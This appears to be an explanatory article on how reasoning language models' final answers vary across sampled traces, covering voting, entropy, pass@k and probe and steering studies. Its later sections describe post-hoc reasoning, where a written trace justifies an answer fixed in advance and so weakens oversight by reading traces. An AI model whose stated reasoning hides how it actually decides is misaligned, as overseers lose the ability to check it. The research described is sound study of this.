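# How much final answers vary when a language model reasons through the same prompt many times

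## Sampled reasoning and the distribution of answers

Many recent large language models write out their reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The model makes new random choices each time it runs, so twenty runs on the same question will usually produce twenty different traces, though the final answers may all match. Researchers have used the spread of answers to get more accurate results and to flag unreliable ones. The spread also bears on whether the reasoning produces the answer or merely accompanies one that the prompt had already fixed.

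### How a model writes a trace

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a prompt (the text that the user supplies), the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the trace and the answer are complete.

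Chance enters only when the model picks the next token. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change between runs, so the same text always gives the same probabilities. But each token picked becomes part of the text that determines later probabilities, so two runs that differ in one early token can diverge widely. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts reasoning models, which sample one of many possible paths, with models that answer without a reasoning trace, whose computation can be described well enough as a single deterministic pass through the network.

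Greedy decoding removes the chance. The routine always takes the most likely token, and every run gives the same trace.

Temperature controls how far the routine departs from that. For a temperature T, the routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 turns them into about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Researchers often exclude unlikely tokens as well, either by keeping a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities reach a given total (top-p, or nucleus sampling). In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues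 (2022) sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and, for most of their models, only from the 40 most likely tokens. Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. Any figure for the spread of answers therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and the effect of those settings has to be measured.

### From traces to a distribution of answers

Write x for the prompt, t for a trace and a for a final answer. The probability of a whole trace, p(t|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it, as Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out formally. For a trace of any length this number is minute. If a trace has 500 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻²³. Two runs will practically never write the same long trace. They can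 easily reach the same answer, though, because a great many traces end there, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all of them:

p(a|x) = Σₜ p(t|x) · p(a|x,t)

The first factor is the chance of writing trace t, and the second is the chance of giving answer a after writing t. The left-hand side, taken over all possible answers, is the answer distribution. Richardson, Feng and colleagues call this the latent-trace model in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*.

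Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model could write only three traces for a yes/no question, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each began with a different token. The most probable trace leads to "no" 95% of the time, and each of the others leads to "yes" 90% of the time. Summing over the traces gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.56. Greedy decoding follows the most probable first token and answers "no", although "yes" is more probable over all traces. Wang and colleagues list this kind of local optimality among the faults of greedy decoding.

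Researchers can't compute the sum for real models because the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length, so they run the model n times and count the answers. The counts need no weighting, because each trace is sampled in proportion to its probability. The runs must be independent draws for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states for tests of code-writing models. A service that returned a stored reply to a repeated prompt would violate this condition.

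### Four measures on twenty traces

Suppose someone asks a model how many minutes a journey takes, and the correct answer is 45. Of 20 sampled reasoning traces, twelve end with the answer 45, five with 50 and three with 65. The estimated answer distribution is 0.60 for 45, 0.25 for 50 and 0.15 for 65.

The agreement rate is the share of traces that end in the most common answer, here 12 out of 20, or 60%.

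Majority vote returns the most common answer, here 45, even when that answer has less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues call this method self-consistency and describe it as sample-and-marginalize. It counts the final answers and ignores the reasoning traces, which approximates the sum above. Self-consistency beat greedy decoding on every model they tried.

Answer entropy describes the whole distribution in one number. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of traces that give each answer and the sum is over the answers. For the journey this gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74, or about 1.35 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.94 nats for the same example. Entropy is zero when every trace gives the same answer, one bit for an even split between two answers, and at most 1.58 bits for three. Unlike the agreement rate, entropy depends on how the minority traces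 are spread across answers. If the eight minority traces had all ended in 50, agreement would still be 60% but entropy would fall to 0.97 bits; if they had ended in eight different answers, entropy would rise to 2.17 bits.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. It became a standard measure for code, where a program can run each attempt against a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing

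pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k traces drawn from the sample, without putting any back, are all wrong. An obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate p̂ = c/n and compute 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. For k above 1 it errs on the low side, as the journey example shows:

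| k | Estimator of Chen and colleagues | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

From k = 9 upwards the estimator gives exactly 1, because the sample holds only eight wrong traces. That certainty comes from the small sample, so n should be large relative to k; Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. A pass@k score for a whole test is also a mean over problems with very unequal chances of success. Chen and colleagues print three of their programming problems on which a single attempt by the same model succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

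Of the four measures, only pass@k depends on which answer is right. If the true journey time were 50 minutes, agreement and entropy would be unchanged, but the vote would return a wrong answer and pass@1 would drop to 0.25. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove more generally that a fall in answer entropy as a trace proceeds does not by itself imply that a valid answer has become more probable.

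### Answers that differ only in wording

Counting answers requires a way to tell when two of them are the same. Wang and colleagues had their models end with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number that followed. They restricted the vote to problems with a fixed set of answers.

Free-form answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently. In the journey example, the twelve correct traces might give their answer as "45" seven times, "45 minutes" three times and "three quarters of an hour" twice. A program that compares strings would count five different answers instead of three, and would report an agreement rate of 35% and an entropy of 2.18 bits. If each of the three wordings had appeared four times, the wrong answer, 50, would have won the vote.

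*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the answers after they are grouped by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", the entropy is zero rather than the 1.58 bits it would be if these counted as three different answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used a second language model, GPT-3.5, to judge the implications. They aimed to catch wrong answers that change with the random seed. An error that the model repeats in every sample, such as a common misconception learned in training, has low semantic entropy,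 so the method misses it.

Once the texts are grouped, each group can be weighted either by adding up the probabilities the model gave to its texts or by counting them. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy computed from counts discrete semantic entropy, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls it cluster-assignment entropy. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as the version based on probabilities. For answers that follow long traces, counting is safer because the raw probability of a text shrinks with every token, so a short trace can outweigh many long ones. Richardson and colleagues call this distortion the length confound. When Wang and colleagues weighted votes by raw probability, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school maths problems was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% with a plain count.

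Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement and can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. These answers are compatible, but the procedure put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the implication test and groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method still requires a judgement about how close two embeddings must be for their answers to be grouped together.

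### How much a small sample can tell

Another sample of twenty traces could give a different distribution of answers. For the journey example, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability of the answer 45 runs from about 39% to 78%.

Unanimous answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Let p be the chance that a trace ends in an answer other than the one observed. The chance that n independent traces all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest value consistent with n unanimous traces at 95% confidence. For large n the solution is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples above 30 but warns that zero events do not show an absence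 of risk. At n = 20 the rule gives 15% and the exact solution is 13.9%, so a model that gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 might still give a different one in up to about one run in seven. If another answer has a true probability of 5%, a set of 20 traces will miss it entirely 36% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% requires about 300 unanimous traces.

Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average. A single sample always gives an estimate of zero, whatever the true distribution. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the average estimate over samples lies below the true value (Jensen's inequality). *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) puts the shortfall at about (r − 1)/(2n) nats for large n, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number of samples. With 20 traces, this is a tolerable 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) for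 three possible answers, but 0.32 bits for ten. When there are more possible answers than samples, some answers must go unseen (*SENECA*, 2026).

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Studies in this literature usually take ten samples per question. At typical sample sizes, entropy computed from counts was on average lower than a reference value computed from 100 samples. The reference is itself an estimate, so the true gap may be larger. Their correction builds on the Good–Turing estimate, an old idea for counting unseen species. It estimates the chance that the next draw gives a new answer as the share of the sample made up of answers that occurred only once. In the journey example no answer occurred only once, so the estimate is zero; had one of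 the three 65s been an 80, it would be 5%. The corrected entropy estimate came closer to the reference for all five models on all four question sets.

Both effects push the same way. A small sample makes a model's answers look more uniform than they are.

### Three views of the spread

Here, an answer is "settled" if the prompt and the model's weights determine it before the first token of the trace is sampled. Resampling (running the model again on the same prompt with new random choices) would then change the wording of the trace but not the answer. Agreement across independent traces should be near 100%, and the entropy of their answers near zero. However, such agreement would not prove that the answer was settled.

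Some researchers and developers oversee models by reading their reasoning traces, hoping to spot bad decisions as they form. This is much less useful if the trace doesn't affect the answer. If the answer changes from run to run, Macar and colleagues argue, a single trace is not enough to explain what the model does.

One view is that the sampled reasoning determines the answer, so random choices during sampling can lead one run to answer 45 minutes and another 50. A second view is that the prompt determines the answer before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning is a justification for it. A third is that the prompt sets the probability of each possible answer, for example 60%, 25% and 15% for three answers, and generating the reasoning selects one of them.

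## The view that the sampled path decides the answer

On this view, a trace is a calculation that the model carries out in writing. Each step depends on the steps before it, and the answer comes from the last one. A run that takes a different step early on can therefore end with a different answer.

Wang and colleagues print several traces that PaLM-540B produced from the same prompt. The problem is to find how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. In the greedy trace, the model leaves out the second stop, subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. In one sampled trace, it calculates 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, which also gives 25.

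Differences between traces might not cause the differences in answers, because the model also samples the answer and could finish a trace with two answers still open, then pick one by chance. To test how open that last choice is, Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 traces per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without special training in reasoning, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each trace, Bahuguna compared the log-probability of the option letter the model gave with that of the best alternative. Even in traces that went against the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter about 700 million times as probable as the best alternative.

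By the time this model reaches the answer, then, the trace has almost entirely determined it. Two runs that give different letters must have diverged somewhere in the reasoning, and some researchers resample from partial traces to find where, which they call a forking point. Bahuguna's result comes from one model, because a planned replication on a second produced no usable data.

### A vote over forty traces

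The main evidence for the view comes from a method designed to raise test scores. In early 2022, researchers usually got reasoned answers from a model through chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding. They gave the model a few worked examples to imitate and scored the single trace it wrote. In March, Wang and colleagues at Google Research kept the prompts but replaced the single trace with a majority vote over 40 traces per question. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the scores. The method needs no further training and no second model to judge the traces.

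They expected it to work because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice. Correct traces should therefore agree with each other more often than faulty ones do.

Some of their results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Task | Greedy | Vote of 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 |
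| code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | GSM8K | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 |
| PaLM-540B | AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 35.8 | 48.3 | 12.5 |
| PaLM-540B | CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 80.7 | 1.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 81.5 | 2.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Tracking four coin flips | 99.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | Joining the last letters of four words | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

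PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and code-davinci-002 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Voting could add little on the coin flips because accuracy was already almost perfect. That wasn't the case on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where PaLM got 21% of the questions wrong without voting. Voting removed only about one in twelve of those errors, compared with about two in five on GSM8K. Either PaLM's wrong answers on CommonsenseQA hardly varied from one sampled path to the next, or they varied and the most common answer was still wrong.

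Wang and colleagues also compared changing the path with changing the prompt. They shuffled the worked examples into 40 different orders, ran LaMDA greedily on each version and took a vote, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled traces from one unchanged prompt raised it to 27.7%. For this model, random choices within the trace varied the answers much more than the order of the examples did. When LaMDA wrote bare equations instead of sentences, voting added only 1.5 points (from 5.0% to 6.5%). They attributed the small gain to the shorter traces, which leave less room for variety, though voting also has few correct answers to draw on when a model is wrong 95% of the time.

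"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (Wang et al., 2022) reports that on GSM8K, the share of sampled answers that matched the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy. It proposes using low agreement as a warning, which would give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

### What a gain from voting proves

A vote can raise the score only if the traces disagree on some questions, because otherwise it returns the answer they all share. For PaLM on GSM8K, the vote must have corrected a wrong greedy answer on at least 17.9% of the problems, so the model gave at least two different answers to the same prompt on at least that share. The share with differing answers is probably higher, because the net gain subtracts problems where the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one and leaves out those where the traces disagreed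 but the vote matched the greedy answer.

This comparison is flawed, however, because the greedy trace isn't typical. For UL2-20B, the smallest of their models, Wang and colleagues also report scores for single sampled traces. On AQuA, the greedy trace scored 23.6%, a single sampled trace averaged 19.7%, and a vote of 40 scored 26.9%. Voting therefore gained 3.3 points over the published greedy baseline and 7.2 points over a single sampled trace. On MultiArith, another arithmetic test, the greedy trace also scored slightly higher than a sampled one.

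With longer traces, the error can go the other way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that greedy decoding made its long-reasoning models repeat themselves more and made scores vary widely between versions of a model. Part of the vote's gain over greedy decoding would then come from avoiding repetition. DeepSeek instead uses the average score of many sampled traces as its baseline.

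The choice of baseline changes the size of the gain, but a gain still implies that the prompt had not settled every answer. The greedy trace is one of the traces the model could write, so it would also reach any answer the prompt had settled. A gain doesn't show, however, that the path alone decides the answer. The vote would gain just as much if the prompt made "25" likely and "40" less likely before the first token, and sampling then picked between them.

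### Why a vote can fail

Spread is necessary for a gain, but it isn't enough. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time. In the scattered case, its other answers fall on three wrong values with 20% each. In the concentrated case, they all fall on one wrong value, which gets 60%. The chance that a vote returns the correct answer, with ties broken at random, is:

| Number of traces | Wrong answers scattered (20%, 20%, 20%) | Wrong answers concentrated (60%) |
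|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 32% |
| 21 | 76% | 17% |
| 101 | 99% | 2% |

A single trace succeeds equally often in both cases. With more traces, the vote becomes nearly certain to be right if the correct answer is the most common one, and nearly certain to be wrong otherwise. The agreement rate can't be used to detect the failure here, because with many traces it settles at 40% where the vote succeeds and at 60% where it fails.

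*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a more optimistic formula. If errors are independent across m samples, the error rate falls from e for a single sample to eᵐ, which is 8% for five samples that are each wrong 60% of the time. But eᵐ is the chance that every sample is wrong, and a vote can fail even when some samples are right. In the scattered case above, a vote of five fails 49% of the time.

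So a test can show no gain from voting even though the answers vary on every question. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model picks the correct one 60% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single trace scores 50% on average. A majority vote over 21 traces scores 83% on the easier half and 17% on the harder half, which also averages 50%. The gain is zero, although the answer entropy is 0.97 bits on every question.

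Something close to this happens on hard questions. Bahuguna measured how much a vote of 64 traces changed accuracy on each GPQA Diamond question, this time against the average single trace. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. The largest loss on a question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. Some of the losses are tiny, such as when the model gets a question right in three of 64 traces and the vote gets it wrong. But voting can change accuracy on a question only if some traces get it right and others don't, so the answer depended on the trace on more than half of these questions.

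### Whether the gain persists in reasoning models

The models of 2022 had learned to imitate worked examples. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length, but at least as of 2025, these models' final answers still vary enough for a vote among samples to make a difference.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for high-school students, the average sampled trace scored 77.9% and a majority vote across traces scored 86.7%. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's report, give the same two figures. The original report gives the size of the vote as 16 traces in one place and 64 in another. The gain is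 also less than three problems out of 30, so it needs support from other tests.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compares single traces with votes over 64 traces for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two years of AIME and two years of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The last column is the share of the single trace's errors that voting removed.

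| Model and test | One sampled trace | Vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 86.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-14B, AIME 2024 | 72.4% | 80.6% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-14B, AIME 2025 | 53.9% | 67.0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-14B, HMMT 2024 | 36.4% | 40.6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-14B, HMMT 2025 | 36.5% | 50.1% | 21% |

On average over the four contests, the vote raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 49.8% to 59.6%, almost matching the 60.8% that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 scored in a single attempt.

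Scores from single runs show the same instability. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took AIME 2024 repeatedly, writing one trace per problem in each run. Its average over 64 runs was 71.8%, but individual runs scored from 60% to 80%, or 18 to 24 problems. If the prompts had determined every answer, every run would have had the same score.

On easier tests the gain from voting is much smaller. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 500 competition maths problems, eight times each. Voting added 1.1 points for the four models that reasoned before answering and 3.5 for the four that didn't. The reasoning models had less room to improve, because they already scored about 95% or more on a single trace. Voting removed 25% of the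 errors in both groups. On the study's four other tests, it removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. A smaller gain may therefore mean only that a test has become easy, not that long reasoning makes voting useless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a similar pattern from work by Costello and colleagues in 2025, in which the benefit of voting fell as further training improved a model's single attempts.

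*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) tests a refinement of majority voting on several reasoning models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Althoubi, however, compared a plain count of votes with seven schemes that weight votes by signs of confidence, such as the length of a trace or the probability of its answer. None of the 280 combinations of scheme, model and test did significantly better than the plain count.

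### Wrong answers that many traces share

The argument for voting depends on wrong answers tending to differ from one another. Althoubi tested this on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong answers randomly chosen from the samples would match. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on the competition maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

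The model also makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its remaining errors come from a different and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Reasoning thus corrected many errors and made the remaining ones more uniform. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On those problems, the vote seemed to produce the correct answer less often with reasoning than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

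Traces can share a mistake without influencing one another. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out the usual formula for the variance of the share of correct votes:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here p is the chance that a vote is correct, N is the number of votes, and ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of two votes. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Repeated runs on one prompt are independent draws, so ρ is zero for a single question. Over a whole test, ρ is positive because a hard question is hard for every run. Independence doesn't help on a question with a concentrated wrong answer, where the share of correct votes approaches 40% as N grows and the majority is reliably wrong.

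Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to a question. For each question, they used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes at those rates and compared them with the votes in a run they had held back. For five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from a public collection with a different procedure, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the procedure accounts for the remainder. At least for the open-weight models, anyone who holds that the sampled path decides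 the answer has to accept that some wrong answers are likely from the start and that sampling many paths will keep producing them.

Agreement is a much weaker sign of accuracy on hard questions than Wang and colleagues found it to be on school maths. In Bahuguna's data, on the questions where each model's traces agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's figure was barely above the 25% expected from guessing and lower than on the questions where its traces agreed least. Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to stop sampling. If at least 75% of eight traces agreed, the procedure accepted their answer, and otherwise it took a vote of 64. This used fewer samples but was no more accurate than taking 64 votes on every question.

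Some agreement between answers on multiple-choice tests has little to do with reasoning. Althoubi describes an audit by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, a sign that some traces had given the same answer because of its position in the list.

The hardest cases for the path view are questions on which every trace makes the same mistake. In a 2025 study that Althoubi also summarises, Tan and colleagues sampled fifteen answers per question and identified the questions where all fifteen were wrong and meant the same as the greedy answer. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Fifteen unanimous samples can't rule out another answer with a probability of up to 18%, so some of these questions may have had a correct path that wasn't sampled. If a question had no correct path, different calculations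 led to the same wrong answer, so the sampled path didn't decide the answer.

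## The view that the answer is settled before the reasoning starts

If the prompt fixes the answer, that would explain why every trace can make the same mistake, since each trace would only justify that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning.

A model could settle on an answer before it starts reasoning because it has already processed the whole prompt when it samples the first token of the trace, and an easy question may need no more computation than that. Cox and colleagues asked five small models whether everyday actions were socially acceptable, and reasoning changed each model's accuracy by less than three points. They also argue that a model with high initial confidence in an answer gains little by deriving it again. If it makes a mistake during the trace, it may do better to return to its first answer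 than to follow the flawed reasoning.

### Two hundred runs of one question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) ran a single question 210 times. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had confidently recommended walking, and Jo tested whether Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, would do the same. The question contains no planted hint, unlike the prompts in many experiments on misleading reasoning.

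Jo tried five system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. One was empty, and one gave the model a role. The others added a fixed answer format, a profile of the user stating that the car was in the driveway, or both. Jo tested each prompt with the model's thinking mode on and off. Each of the ten combinations was run once with greedy decoding and 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The model recommended walking in 194 runs, driving in ten and neither in six. It recommended walking in all ten greedy runs. The table gives the share of the 20 sampled runs for each combination in which it recommended walking.

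| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role | 90% | 90% |
| Role and answer format | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, format and profile | 100% | 85% |

Thinking mode barely helped, lowering the number of sampled runs that recommended walking from 95 out of 100 to 89. The fixed format has a slot for an action, and Jo suggests that filling it early settles the answer. In one trace, the model considered walking speed and the weather, noted that the car might already be near the car wash, and recommended walking without working out where the car was.

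At first, thinking seemed to help much more. Jo had limited each run to 1,024 tokens, and in thinking mode only 45% to 95% of the runs, depending on the system prompt, recommended walking. But 31 of the 35 thinking runs without a recommendation had hit the limit before answering. Jo repeated the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which none of them reached, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

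Another copy of Qwen3-8B labelled the answers. Its labels matched the human labels on 62 of 64 test cases, and Jo checked 20 labels by hand and found no errors.

The study has one author and tests one small model on one question, which Jo chose because another model had already got it wrong. It therefore can't show how common such questions are. The nearly uniform answers also don't show when the model arrived at them. Walking is usually the sensible choice for 100 metres, so each trace might reach the same wrong conclusion by its own reasoning. Showing when the model settled on its answer requires evidence from inside the model.

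### Predicting the answer before the trace

A language model's layers represent each token as numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to predict something, such as the model's final answer. If a probe can predict the answer from activations computed before the reasoning trace begins, those activations already contained information about the answer.

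Cox and colleagues trained probes on two Gemma 2 models from Google and three Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions in four areas, with 500 questions per area for training the probes and 500 for testing them. To build each probe, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its activations at that token pointed in the resulting direction. They sampled all outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and do not describe running any question more than once.

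They report the results as AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" question than to a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
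| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The probes worked best where reasoning added least. They also predicted the models' wrong answers. The smallest Qwen model answered only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, but its probe had an AUC of 0.988. A probe that only detected the correct answer would have done much worse.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar result for actions. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a set of software tools and requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The decision that the probe detected before the reasoning matched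 the one it detected at the end in just over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed up to one decision in five. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the recommended sampling settings and, like Cox and colleagues, describe no repeated runs.

The strongest evidence from large models comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They collected one response per question from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) at a temperature of 0.6 and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at a temperature of 1. Their probe combined the activations of all the tokens so far, because a probe on a single token did little better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the trace. Its confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at the first step and stayed there in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1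 traces and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved gradually over the trace. The text of the trace revealed the answer at about the same rate. Smaller DeepSeek models came closer to this pattern even on MMLU, perhaps because a small model may have to work out answers that a large one can recall.

Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Probes were considerably weaker on it than on the other five models for every task except anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace, because their training rewards them for using it.

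### Changing the answer by steering

A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without affecting it. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs.

Cox and colleagues took the probe's direction, which separated "yes" from "no" before the trace, and added it at every token the model generated. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, because a model so damaged that it was guessing would change its yes/no answer half the time. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random steering for all five models on all four tasks. In one example, the model had correctly rejected a claim about the footballer Lionel Messi, but under steering it wrote that he was a basketball player and accepted the claim.

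In other cases, the steered trace contained correct premises but ended in an answer that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer token directly. They also had another model classify traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In 108 of a random sample of 200, the reasoning contained false premises and the conclusion didn't follow from them. In GPT-OSS 20B, steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did, even on the anachronism questions, where the probe worked well.

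Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. They steered towards or away from a tool call on 100 test cases for each direction, model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, these shares of the decisions flipped:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
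| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure at this setting is 11%. As a control, steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions. When a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

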